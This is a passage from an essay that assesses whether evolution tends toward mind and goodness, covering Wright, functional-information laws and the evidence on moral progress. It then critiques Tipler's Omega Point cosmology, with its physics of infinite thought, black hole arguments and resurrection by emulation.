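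Wright mostly needs the upper limit to rise, and it does so even under a passive trend such as a random walk. In the example, a lineage that never dies out will eventually reach any level. It will take 110 rounds on average to reach level 11 and 10,100 rounds to reach level 101, so a level about nine times as high takes about ninety times as long. Wright is therefore safe in saying "given long enough", but this leaves open whether a planet has long enough before its star makes it uninhabitable. Under a passive trend, the lineages at the top are also as likely to fall as to rise.

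McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later argued that complexity does tend to grow, even without selection. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), they propose a zero-force law under which diversity and complexity increase on average wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. The pickets of a new fence start out identical, but then one warps, another loses its paint and a third gets a chip, until no two are alike. Copies of a gene or segments of a worm should become different from one another for the same reason.

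By "complexity", McShea and Brandon mean only how much the parts of a thing differ from one another. By this definition, the old fence is more complex than the new one, even though it is no better at keeping a dog in. The tendency toward complexity is compatible with the evidence from mammal backbones, since selection may have been holding it back there. It gives evolution more varied material to work with, but it does not lead toward mind any more than toward disease.

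Teilhard's law tied consciousness to complexity, and anyone who rejects that link has to look for a trend in minds directly. The evidence from brains, which leave impressions in fossil skulls, is mixed. Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar reported in 2010 that brains had grown relative to bodies in some groups of mammals but not others, and that this growth was associated with living in stable social groups. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022 that after the asteroid killed the dinosaurs, mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because their bodies grew faster. Several lineages later evolved relatively larger brains independently. This is about the closest natural equivalent to Wright's experiment, and the result partly supports him. Clever animals did replace those that had died out, but only after millions of years in which being big seems to have been a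 greater advantage than being clever.

### Convergence and the major transitions

Gould had argued that if the history of life were rerun, nothing like us would be likely to appear. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He pointed to the many cases in which separate lineages have evolved the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes built like cameras, though their common ancestor did not. Bats and dolphins both find prey by echo. Conway Morris thinks that only a few designs work well, that evolution repeatedly produces them, and that intelligence like ours is one of them.

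Convergence is good evidence that eyes were likely to evolve, but much weaker evidence that civilisation-building intelligence was. Crows, apes and dolphins became clever separately, but only one lineage has built cities. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought such intelligence should have evolved more than once if it were so useful. One answer is that the first species to develop it takes over the planet too quickly for a second to emerge. That would explain why no rival has appeared since, but not why animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before any species developed it. In Australia, which was cut off for tens of millions of years, marsupials evolved counterparts of the wolf and the mole but not of humans.

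Wright has better support in the major transitions in evolution, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in their 1995 book of that name. In most of these, things that could once reproduce on their own could then do so only as parts of something larger. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. One simple cell began living inside another and became the mitochondrion, which supplies our cells with energy. Single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. The last transition on their list is from primate societies to human societies with language.

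Each transition had to overcome the same problem. A part that reproduces at the expense of the whole will spread until the whole collapses. Bodies avoid this mainly by starting from a single cell. Almost all the cells in an animal are then genetically identical, so a liver cell loses nothing in evolutionary terms by supporting the sperm or eggs. Cancer occurs when mutation breaks this arrangement. This fits Wright's account closely, because cooperation spreads where the parts share a fate.

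Even so, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry denied that there is any theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. They described a handful of events in about four billion years, and the union that produced cells with mitochondria seems to have succeeded only once. Joining a larger whole also isn't necessarily good for the parts. A human body kills tens of billions of its own damaged or unneeded cells every day. Cells presumably don't mind, but people who look forward to humanity becoming part of a higher organism might object to being treated this way.

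### The law of increasing functional information

The fossil evidence for growing complexity is equivocal, but that would matter less if a law of nature made complexity grow. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) proposed such a law in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. They argue that stars, minerals and living things all consist of many parts that can combine in a vast number of ways, that some process keeps producing new combinations, and that some combinations last while others do not. For a mineral, "selection" means little more than that some crystals are more stable than others.

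They measure the result by functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. Pick a function x and a degree of performance Eₓ. If F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least that well, the functional information in bits is

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, give the example of a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" would probably work, and so would some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) possible strings would work. That is a fraction of about 7 × 10⁻¹², which gives about 37 bits of functional information. The figure would be 0 bits if every string worked and about 47 if only one did. If a stricter dispatcher responded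 to only ten of the strings, it would rise to about 44 bits, because working messages would be rarer.

The proposed law is that functional information will increase when many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. It is hard to see how this could be false, since configurations that perform better are rarer by definition, and so any selection that improves performance will raise functional information. But the law is conditional, like the laws that Popper contrasted with trends, and it can't be used to predict whether the conditions will last. Wong and colleagues accept this. In their examples, a star stops making elements when it explodes, and minerals almost stop evolving if their planet freezes.

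Biologists criticized the proposal. Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, objects to outsiders who propose new principles of evolution without learning the established ones. He holds that genomes have become more complicated mainly in species with small populations, where selection is too weak to remove useless additions. If he is right, much of the complexity Wright admires consists of such additions. Jerry Coyne, who discusses the paper in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), adds the example of tapeworms, which became simpler when they lost the gut and many of the sense organs that a parasite doesn't need. Lynch thinks only a few lineages have become more complex, but Coyne thinks most multicellular organisms have.

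The tapeworm does not quite refute the law, because Wong and colleagues had already said that an organism may lose some functions while its functional information for a selected function increases, and tapeworms are very good at living in intestines. But this defence makes the law useless to anyone who hopes that evolution leads to more mind. Either the law predicts growing complexity, in which case tapeworms are a counterexample, or it predicts only that things get better at whatever selection favours, which an organism can do by losing its brain.

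Critics also doubt that anyone can test the law. Sara Walker, who works on a rival theory of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she could not see what an experiment would look for. Robert Hazen, one of the law's main proponents, admits that nobody can calculate the functional information of even a single cell. He says the motions of the asteroid belt are also too complicated to calculate exactly, but we understand them well enough to fly spacecraft through it. The comparison doesn't help him much, because astronomers can check their approximations against where the asteroids are. Wong and colleagues do offer one test. They suggest that on Saturn's moon Titan, selection may favour graphene, a form of carbon that can store hydrogen and so might help to replenish the methane in the atmosphere. NASA's planned Dragonfly probe could look for it, but even if it found graphene, a chemist might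 be able to explain it without any new law.

The idea still has supporters. Carnegie Science, where Hazen and Wong work, reports that more than ninety experts attended a workshop on it in late 2024, and that the two have since written a popular book. Publishers Weekly's 2026 review of the book, *Time's Second Arrow*, found that they struggle to show that their law explains or predicts anything. A biology paper published in March 2026, *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, accepts the law as a "quantitative formulation" of evolution's direction, even though Hazen and Wong can't compute the quantity it uses for a cell.

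The law's proponents do not think it has anything to do with goodness. The biologist Root-Bernstein accused them of putting human beings at the centre. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that they had never claimed any "objective moral value to the presence of more functional information". They also denied that any agent drives nature toward a goal.

### From cooperation to goodness

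Wright does want to connect evolution to goodness. He supposes that complex information processing brings consciousness, and that nothing could be right or wrong without consciousness, since a planet of unfeeling robots would contain nobody to hurt. Evolution has therefore produced a world in which things matter, and more consciousness means that more is at stake. But things could still go badly, and Wright says this development is morally neutral because it also made Pol Pot's crimes possible.

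Wright bases the rest of his argument on cooperation. Natural selection made animals care for their relatives and then, in some species, for unrelated partners who return favours. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the second kind of cooperation. Commerce extended cooperation further. As Wright says, you don't have to love the people who built your Toyota, but it is unwise to bomb them. In *Why We Think They Hate Us*, an excerpt in Cato Unbound from a later book, he argues that our ability to see things from other people's point of view grows when we see our relations with them as non-zero-sum and shrinks when we see those relations as zero-sum.

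This is plausible, but it differs from the third premise because it ties goodwill to needing other people rather than to intelligence. In Wright's favourite experiment, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes, and they were soon insulting and hitting each other. He then gave them shared problems, such as a broken-down truck that they all depended on, and some of the enemies became friends. The boys were no more intelligent than before, but they now needed each other's help.

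Games can also change for the worse, and people often cooperate within a group against another group. Wright quotes the biologist Richard Alexander that the other side of "within-group amity" is "between-group enmity". He says, for example, that the Greek cities came to treat one another decently because they needed one another against Persia. But Athens killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children in 416 BC, more than sixty years after the Greeks had driven the Persians out. Wright replies that trade draws people together without a common enemy, and that a planetary society will unite against dangers such as environmental collapse. It may, though countries that face the same danger can still fight over who should pay to avert it.

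Trade also has victims. Between 1800 and 1860, cotton linked the American South, the mills of Lancashire and customers around the world in the kind of network Wright describes, while the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from under a million to about four million. Similar arrangements are common in biology. A tapeworm can thrive in a body whose cells cooperate perfectly, and Lynch notes that parasites make up a large fraction of all organisms.

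Farm animals are the hardest case for Wright. By the standard he applies to genes, domestication is a very successful non-zero-sum interaction, because people get meat and eggs and chickens have become the most numerous birds on Earth. But most of those chickens live short lives in crowded sheds. Two species' Darwinian interests can overlap almost completely while one of them suffers, so we can't infer anything about welfare from the growth of shared genetic interests.

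Evidence of a moral trend would have to cover everyone affected, including outsiders and animals, because a group can look kinder if we leave out its victims. The trend would also have to last through changes in power and prosperity. To support the third premise, the evidence would have to show that kindness grows with understanding, even where nobody gains from being kind.

Some of the evidence suggests moral progress. Steven Pinker collected much of it in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which shows that the murder rate in Western Europe fell from dozens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one. Every country has now abolished legal slavery, and many abolitionists had nothing to gain from abolition. The evidence on war is less clear. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it stood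 out statistically from the two centuries of wars he examined. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in 1961, while the human population has less than tripled. There is a respectable case for moral progress over the last few centuries if only people count, but someone who also counts animals may well conclude that things have been getting worse, and that the most knowledgeable generation in history is responsible.

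### Wright on artificial intelligence

At the end of his summary of *Nonzero*, Wright says that evolution shows signs of raising the ratio of good to bad, but he never promised that this trend would ensure our welfare. He qualifies the claim slightly, saying that evolution at the very least gives our species the option of raising that ratio, with strong incentives to do so.

His 2026 book, *The God Test*, applies this to AI. In an interview about the book on *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he discusses his view that AI is a threshold on the scale of the whole history of life, and that responding to it will require new forms of international governance and a wider moral perspective. The Publishers Weekly review of *The God Test* quotes him as saying that our decisions could lead to "irreversible dystopia, even catastrophe" or to a much better world. The reviewer found the book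 intriguing but unconvincing. Wright told Fortune (2026) that AI would be "an earthquake" in economic, political and personal life. He acknowledges that such changes are easy to miss. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026), he recalls talking to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and failing to grasp the power of Hinton's approach.

His publisher, Simon & Schuster, says the book presents AI as something that could give humanity a unifying sense of purpose, much like the broken-down truck at Sherif's camp. But governments and companies are also competing to have the best AI, and Wright's own theory implies that people who see themselves in such a contest will find it harder to sympathise with their rivals. And if people learned to respect distant strangers largely because they needed them to build their cars, as the theory suggests, a superintelligence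 that could build everything for itself would need some other reason to respect us.

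## Tipler's physics of life at the end of the universe

Wright's argument requires a great deal of time, and there may not be enough. Minds use energy, so even a reliable trend toward mind would stop once the stars had burned out and no usable energy was left. In *Time Without End*, Freeman Dyson (1979) said that studying the first three minutes of the universe had become respectable, but physicists still wrote about its end as if they hoped nobody would take them seriously. He wanted to calculate whether life could last for ever.

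Dyson assumed that a mind depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so that life could move into whatever material suited a colder universe. He also assumed that a copy of a creature running at half the temperature would live at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. A society could therefore cool along with the universe, thinking ever more slowly and using ever less power. But as a body cools, its ability to radiate heat falls faster than the heat its thinking produces, so a cold enough mind would overheat. Dyson proposed that life hibernate, staying awake for a shrinking share of the time and shedding heat while it slept. On one such schedule, the number of thoughts grows without limit, though only as the fourth root of time, and the total energy used is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity could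 live forever on no more energy than the Sun gives off in eight hours.

This works in a universe that expands for ever and keeps slowing down. Dyson also considered a closed universe, in which space curves back on itself like the surface of a ball. In his model, the expansion eventually reverses and everything falls together in a "big crunch". Prospect's *The science of eternity* describes a sky that would become hotter than the fires inside the stars. Dyson said such a universe gave him claustrophobia, and calculated that nobody could fit an endless life into it. Tipler wondered whether Dyson was right. He told the science journalist John Horgan that Dyson's paper was his original inspiration (*Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, 2024).

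### The Final Anthropic Principle

In their 1986 book, Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow turned Dyson's hope into the Final Anthropic Principle, which holds that intelligence must arise and, in the wording of Counterbalance's *The Strong Anthropic Principle*, "will never die out". Ordinary anthropic reasoning starts from the undisputed point that we can only observe a universe where observers can live. That doesn't show that intelligence will survive, because a universe that permits observers today may not permit them for ever.

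Barrow and Tipler admitted that the principle was speculative. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner, reviewing their book, proposed calling it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP. Fred Hallberg was similarly critical but more polite in *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. He thought they had corrected Teilhard's factual errors but added worse psychological and religious ones. Rem Edwards, in *The Final Anthropic Principle*, reads the principle as a claim about purpose, that our universe exists because it helps to bring God into being.

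The two physicists said that the principle belongs to physics and so has no moral content of its own. But they called its truth a precondition for moral values to go on existing, since a lifeless universe would contain none, and they thought it seemed to imply that the cosmos improves. The claim about preconditions is true, but it doesn't support the claim about improvement, because a precondition for good can also be a precondition for evil, as oxygen is for both human kindness and murder.

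Barrow and Tipler did not expect human beings to survive. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is the universe an accident?*, they wrote that our species is doomed but that "our civilization and indeed the values we care about may not be", because intelligent machines could inherit them. The machines might not keep those values, since the Final Anthropic Principle doesn't determine what they will value. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) defines life as information that natural selection preserves, and accepts that cars are alive by this definition. When people object that there is more to life than processing information, he answers that loving and listening to music are also information processing when described in the language of physics. This is true, but it is also true of harmful activities such as guiding a missile. If the Final Anthropic Principle were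 true, computation would continue for ever, which gives some support to the claim that the universe leads to more mind. Showing that this mind is good would take another argument, which Tipler later offered.

### Infinite thought in finite time

The kind of closed universe Tipler had in mind lasts for a finite time by any ordinary clock. But he thought a living thing should measure its life by how many thoughts it has, and a mind that speeds up quickly enough can have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time.

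Suppose a mind has an hour left and its speed is proportional to 1/(time left). It has as many thoughts in the first half hour as in the next quarter hour, because it works twice as fast for half as long. The same holds for every later halving of the time left, and there are infinitely many of these, so the total number of thoughts is infinite. If its speed is proportional only to 1/√(time left), each halving yields about 71 per cent as many thoughts as the one before, and the total is finite even though the speed still rises without limit.

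| Minutes left | Thoughts if speed is proportional to 1/(time left) | Thoughts if speed is proportional to 1/√(time left) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 to 15 | 1,000 | 707 |
| 15 to 7.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 7.5 to 3.75 | 1,000 | 354 |
| All the rest | infinite | 854 |
| Total | infinite | 3,414 |

This is why life in Dyson's closed universe can have only a finite number of thoughts. In a smooth collapse, the temperature of the background radiation, and with it the speed of life, rises as 1/(time left)^(2/3). Each halving of the time left therefore yields about 79 per cent as many thoughts as the one before. Life could run faster by staying hotter than the background, but Dyson found that it would then need infinite energy.

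Tipler believed that life could get energy from the uneven collapse of the universe. A real universe would not collapse at exactly the same rate in every direction. Radiation travelling along a direction that is shrinking quickly gains more energy than radiation travelling across it, so the sky becomes hotter in some directions than in others. An engine can run on this temperature difference, as a steam engine does. The most useful case is a universe that shrinks along one direction while staying roughly the same size in the other two, like a ball being squashed into a pancake. The energy comes from gravity. Gravitational energy is negative and becomes more negative as things fall together, so the energy available for other purposes can grow without limit while the total stays the same.

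Thermodynamics sets a price on each thought. Recording one bit irreversibly takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If P is the available power, the number of bits that life can record before the end is therefore at most

I = ∫ P/(kT ln 2) dt.

In the collapse that Tipler favours, the available energy grows as 1/τ, where τ is the time left, so the power grows as 1/τ². The temperature grows only as 1/τ^(1/3). Dividing the power by the temperature gives a recording rate that can grow as 1/τ^(5/3), which is faster than the 1/τ required. Each halving of the time left allows about 1.6 times as many bits as the one before, so the total is infinite.

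The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that there would be enough energy for thought. No atom could survive the heat, so Tipler proposed moving all information out of matter and into waves that fill the universe. Later, life would have to store this information in ever heavier kinds of particle, which may or may not exist.

The last moments pose another difficulty. At any time before the end, a mind has had only finitely many thoughts, so infinitely many must fit into the time left, however short. Many physicists suspect that time stops having its usual meaning below the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Between ten billion years before the end and that point, the remaining time halves only about 200 times. If no thought can be shorter than the Planck time, the total number of thoughts is finite, though it may be enormous. Tipler told Horgan that almost all the computation would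 happen when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, the corresponding limit for distance. He believes that a theory of quantum gravity from the 1960s lets us apply familiar physics even there, but nobody has been able to test it at anything like that scale.

### Why there can be no horizons

An event horizon is a boundary beyond which signals can never reach a given observer. In a smoothly collapsing closed universe filled with ordinary matter, light has time to travel around space only once between the big bang and the crunch. Near the end, distant regions permanently lose the ability to exchange signals, then neighbouring regions do, and eventually so do the two halves of a single brain, even if it has plenty of energy.

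Tipler took his solution from the physicist Charles Misner. If space shrinks about seventyfold in one direction while the other directions hold steady, light can circle the universe once in that direction. If space then shrinks the same way in a second direction and a third, light can circle the universe in those directions too. Repeating this an infinite number of times removes the horizons. Misner had proposed it for the beginning of the universe, to explain why opposite sides of the sky have the same temperature, but he gave the idea up because a universe would be extremely unlikely to behave like this.

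Tipler thought that a civilisation could steer such a collapse with well-timed pushes instead of relying on luck. The equations for the collapse are chaotic, so a small push at the right moment has large effects later. A child balances a broom on her palm in a similar way, by making small movements of her hand. Tipler never really describes how life would push the universe. He cites experiments in which researchers steered chaotic systems with small adjustments, but those researchers could reach the controls. To steer the universe, life would have to occupy all of it and then push in concert. Its distant parts would need to keep to a common plan before light had gone round the universe often enough for them to discuss it.

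If the steering worked, every observer would eventually be able to receive signals from everywhere. In Roger Penrose's description of the edge of spacetime, two histories end at the same point if exactly the same events can send signals to both. Without event horizons, this is true of all histories, so the whole universe ends at a single point, which Tipler called the Omega Point. It is a final state of a collapsing universe in which life processes infinite information, whereas Teilhard's Omega is a divine person who already exists.

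### The postulate of 1994

In 1994 Tipler assumed that life goes on for ever and asked what the universe would have to be like, without claiming to derive all this from known physics. His assumption requires that information processing continue along at least one history to the end of time, that the total processed be infinite, and that the amount stored grow without limit. He added the last condition because a mind with a fixed memory would eventually start repeating itself. In a later chapter of his book he offers a philosophical proof that life must last for ever, but in the physics he treats it as a postulate.

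Tipler recommended the postulate because "a beautiful postulate is more likely to be correct than an ugly one". A visit to a Nazi death camp had strengthened his conviction that nothing is uglier than extermination. But the camp was real, and its ugliness was no reason to think otherwise.

A hypothesis that begins as a hope can still be true, and Tipler, to his credit, made numerical predictions that could test his. He wanted the Higgs boson, a particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass, to be as heavy as possible, because this would give life the best chance of slowing the collapse while it moved its information out of matter. He therefore predicted the largest mass he thought compatible with a stable universe. Particle masses below are in GeV, and a proton has a mass of just under one GeV. The Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, is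 in kilometres per second per megaparsec.

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction in 1994 | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of space | Closed, but very nearly flat | Flat to within a fraction of a per cent, so possibly closed |
| Top quark | 185 ± 20 | About 173 |
| Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 | 125 |
| Hubble constant | 45 or less | 67 to 73 |

Tipler's apparently successful prediction of the top quark's mass doesn't set his theory apart, because, as he noted, two rival theories predicted the same mass. He proposed looking for the Higgs boson to distinguish his theory from the others. Physicists found it in 2012, at a little over half the mass he had predicted. He told Horgan that most of his predictions were wrong, and blamed a mistaken assumption about when the universe would accelerate, which he called the worst mistake of his life. The admission was commendable, but he kept the theory,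 and the failed predictions leave less reason to accept it.

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed the book for Nature in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". That is fair to the book's tone, since Tipler claimed that theology was now a branch of physics and that he could infer the existence of God by calculation. It is a little unfair to his predictions, because Tipler specified which measurements would prove him wrong, and pseudoscientists seldom do that.

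### From postulate to claimed proof

By the time he spoke to Horgan, Tipler believed he could prove what he had once assumed. The proof begins with black holes. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes slowly radiate energy and shrink. He concluded that one that evaporated completely would destroy the information about whatever had fallen into it. This conflicts with unitarity, the rule in quantum theory that the complete state of an isolated system at one time fixes its state at all earlier and later times. Unitarity implies that if you burned a book, you could in principle reconstruct the text from a perfect record of the smoke, ash and light.

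Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, assumes that Hawking's result and unitarity are both correct. It follows that no black hole can finish evaporating. In a universe that lasted forever they all would, so the universe must end first. He infers that it must be closed and collapse. He may be right, but most of us would re-examine the two assumptions before concluding that the universe must end.

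The astronomer Martin Rees raised this objection at a conference at Windsor Castle. Tipler (2007) reports in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that Rees said many physicists, himself included, did not accept Hawking's proof that black hole evaporation breaks unitarity. Tipler replied that they still had to explain how the information gets out, and that every explanation except his own required new laws of physics.

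That reply has become weaker with time. Hawking changed his mind in 2004 and accepted that information survives. In 2019 two groups of physicists applied quantum theory to gravity in a fairly standard way to calculate how the entropy of the escaping radiation changes as a black hole evaporates. They found that it rises and then falls, as it should if the information comes out. Physicists still argue about how the information escapes, and about whether calculations in simplified models hold for real black holes, but most now expect that it does escape. If so, a universe full of evaporating black holes can last for ever without breaking unitarity, and the premise of Tipler's proof is false.

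The next part of the proof is meant to rule out horizons. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region can hold only so much information, and his limit is

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2),

where E is the energy in the region, R is its radius, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Tipler applies this to the crunch. If there were horizons, R would be the radius of a horizon, which shrinks to nothing at the end. The information, and the entropy with it, would have to shrink to nothing as well. But the second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of the universe cannot fall, so there can be no horizons.

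Bekenstein later accepted Raphael Bousso's new version of the limit, which does not force the entropy to zero. Tipler (2008), in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model*, acknowledges this but says that Bekenstein was right the first time, and warns against rewriting a law because one dislikes its consequences. The warning is sound in general, but physicists had grounds besides dislike for changing this law. Bekenstein's original arguments were about objects whose own gravity is fairly weak, and gravity is nowhere stronger than in the last moments of a collapsing universe.

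Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a closed universe could collapse are free of horizons. Tipler says the universe can't drift into such an improbable state by itself without violating the second law of thermodynamics. Life could steer it there, so he concludes that life must survive to the end to do so. The steering requires infinitely many adjustments, so life must also process an infinite amount of information.

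If we grant Tipler everything up to this point, he has shown that several laws, as he applies them, together require an event with a probability of zero. The conclusion would usually be that he has misapplied one of the laws, but Tipler concludes that somebody will make the event happen. The need for someone to cause the event doesn't show that anyone will, just as Teilhard's need for a personal centre didn't show that Omega exists.

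Tipler goes further and claims that unitarity is itself a form of teleology. If the present state of the universe fixes the future, the future state equally fixes the present, so he thinks we can explain what happens now by the universe's ultimate goal. The equations do run both ways. From the final positions and speeds of the balls on a perfect snooker table, you could work out how they lay before the first shot. But that wouldn't show that anyone arranged them so that they would end up there. Likewise, the universe's final state is a goal only if something aims at it, and the reversibility of the equations doesn't show that anything does.

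Unlike Wright and Conway Morris, Tipler sides with the evolutionists who think that intelligence was a fluke. He cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of intelligence evolving on a suitable planet is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Tipler thinks the end of time guarantees mind, so he doesn't need a trend in the fossil record. His theory therefore depends entirely on the physics and not on the disputes about complexity.

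### The accelerating universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that certain distant exploding stars were fainter, and so farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This meant that the expansion was speeding up. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space grows.

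If the acceleration continues for ever, there will be no crunch and no Omega Point, and Dyson's plan will fail too. An accelerating universe has horizons that limit each civilisation to a finite supply of energy. It also has a lowest possible temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero by the figures in Tipler's paper, so life can't keep cooling down to use less energy per thought. Barrow and Tipler had shown in 1986 that endless acceleration would wipe out intelligent life.

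The physicist David Deutsch had been Tipler's most able defender. In 1997 he accepted much of the physics but rejected the theology. By 2011 he thought observations had ruled the theory out.

Tipler drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that life must survive, so the acceleration must stop, and that our descendants will stop it. In his account, empty space contains a large positive energy that the Higgs field would cancel exactly if the field were in its lowest state. It is not quite in that state, he says, because the universe contains more matter than antimatter, and we observe the small remainder as dark energy. If our descendants learned to turn matter entirely into energy, they would have every reason to do so, because turning hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases only 0.7 per cent of the energy in its mass. Tipler says that advanced life ought to look like "a horde of locusts,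 devouring all matter in its domain". As our descendants used up the matter, the Higgs field would sink to its lowest state, the acceleration would end, and the universe would eventually collapse.

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, our descendants can never travel beyond a distance that is now about ten billion light years, but Tipler thinks that the matter beyond that limit must disappear too. He infers that there is roughly one intelligent species for every region of that size, and that each will remove the matter in its own region without ever having been in contact with the others. Yet he had just cited a chance of one in 10^1,000,000 that intelligence evolves on any given planet. He overrides those odds by appealing to his proof that life must survive to the end of the universe. That proof depends on his argument about black holes, so his reply to the astronomers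 does too.

Physicists have no evidence for the link between dark energy and the surplus of matter either. Tipler proposes a test of a related idea, that the radiation left over from the big bang is not ordinary light. If he is right, this radiation should pass through certain filters more easily than light would. He told Horgan that he sees the expected signal every time he looks, using apparatus that the investor Peter Thiel paid for. If other laboratories found the signal too, that would be a great discovery about radiation, but it would not show that anyone will burn up the galaxies.

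### Could the universe collapse after all?

Recent measurements have made a future collapse somewhat more plausible. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025 its team reported results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other data, the results fit weakening dark energy better than constant dark energy. The strength of this preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team included. Physicists usually require five sigma before they announce a discovery. Later that year, a recalibration of the catalogue that had given 4.2 sigma lowered the figure to 3.2.

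Weakening dark energy does not imply a collapse. It may fade to nothing, in which case the universe will keep expanding, only more gently. A collapse requires something to reverse the expansion. In 2025, Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye proposed a model in which dark energy consists of a very light particle field and a negative cosmological constant, which pulls space together. In their best fit to the data, the universe stops growing about 11 billion years from now and ends about 9 billion years later, at a total age of some 33 billion years. In an earlier model, published in 2022 by Cosmin Andrei, Anna Ijjas and Paul Steinhardt, contraction could begin within about 100 million years. Both are serious proposals, but the present data cannot distinguish them from models in which the universe expands for ever.

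A collapse of this kind would remove only one objection to Tipler. It would count against his later theory, in which dark energy declines because living things destroy matter. If dark energy is already declining without life's help, that explanation is wrong. A collapse also would not show that space is closed. In the models of 1979 and 1994, a universe that recollapsed also curved back on itself, so life could fill it and light could travel around it. But a negative cosmological constant makes even an infinite universe collapse, and no civilisation could fill or steer one. Tipler had excluded universes with a negative constant, using arguments he promised to publish elsewhere.

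The collapse would also have to proceed differently in different directions, because those differences were to be Tipler's source of energy. Andrei, Ijjas and Steinhardt describe a slow contraction that smooths them out. In their theory the universe then bounces into a new expansion, so time doesn't end there. If the universe did end in an ordinary crunch, horizons would form unless someone prevented them. The last minds would then have a finite number of thoughts left and would lose contact with one another before finishing them.

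## Tipler's argument that the final mind will be loving

In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler argues that the minds near the end of time will be loving, and that they will bring back everyone who has ever lived and keep them happy for ever. This needs its own argument, because a mind could have infinitely many thoughts and devote them all to cruelty. Tipler reasons that life can steer the collapse of the universe only if it cooperates everywhere, and he thinks cooperation generally goes with altruism. He adds that altruists do better than selfish players in games they repeat often enough, and that resurrecting the human race would use almost none of these minds' resources, which grow without limit.

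### Resurrection by emulation

Tipler thinks a person is a program that runs on a brain. If a computer ran the same program in enough detail, he thinks the result would be the same person, as conscious as before. He calls a simulation this exact an emulation. The machines of the far future could resume the program from the moment of death, give the person a younger body and a pleasant world, and let them have new experiences. The dead would not notice the wait, even if it lasted trillions of years.

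With a large enough computer, the machines could emulate everyone who has ever lived without needing any record of us, by running every possible state of a human being. By Bekenstein's limit on information, a sphere with a radius of one metre and a mass of 100 kilograms can hold at most about 3 × 10^45 bits. A human being fits inside such a sphere, so a human being can be in at most about 10^(10^45) states. Tipler also considers emulating every possible state of the visible universe, which would take about 10^(10^123) bits. By his figures, that much memory would be available when about 10^(−10^123) seconds remain, far less than the Planck time.

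This method would recover your life in the way that a library of every possible book contains your biography. The library would also contain a biography in which you murdered your sister, and the librarian could not tell which was true. Tipler accepts that the computer would resurrect people who never lived in our history. He answers that they lived in other branches of the universe, because he believes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which everything that can happen does happen in some branch.

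The philosopher Antony Flew objected that a replica of a dead man is only a replica. Tipler replies that in quantum mechanics nobody can tell apart two systems in the same state, even in principle, and exchanging them changes nothing. He concludes that a replica in the same state as the original is the original. But two oxygen molecules in the same state still weigh twice as much as one, so being indistinguishable does not make them a single thing. Tipler's better reply is that our bodies constantly replace their atoms and our brains rebuild memories from fragments, so only an imperfect pattern survives from one year to the next anyway. At a colloquium in 1990, Flew partly conceded. He said that if someone did make such copies, it would be reasonable to stretch the word "person" to cover them, and to care about one's copy as one cares about one's future self.

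The philosopher Graham Oppy concedes less, arguing in *Colonising the Galaxies* that an emulation only represents a person and that nothing in the computer is conscious. He may be right, but he treats this as obvious when philosophers dispute it. They have not settled whether consciousness is more like a storm, which makes nothing wet when it is simulated, or a calculation, which still produces the answer.

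### Why anyone would raise the dead

Tipler asks separately whether the final minds will resurrect us and whether they will then keep us alive. He thinks they will resurrect us out of curiosity. He argues that life needs ever more knowledge to survive, so it will eventually simulate every past that could have led to its present, much as biologists now try to recreate the first living things.

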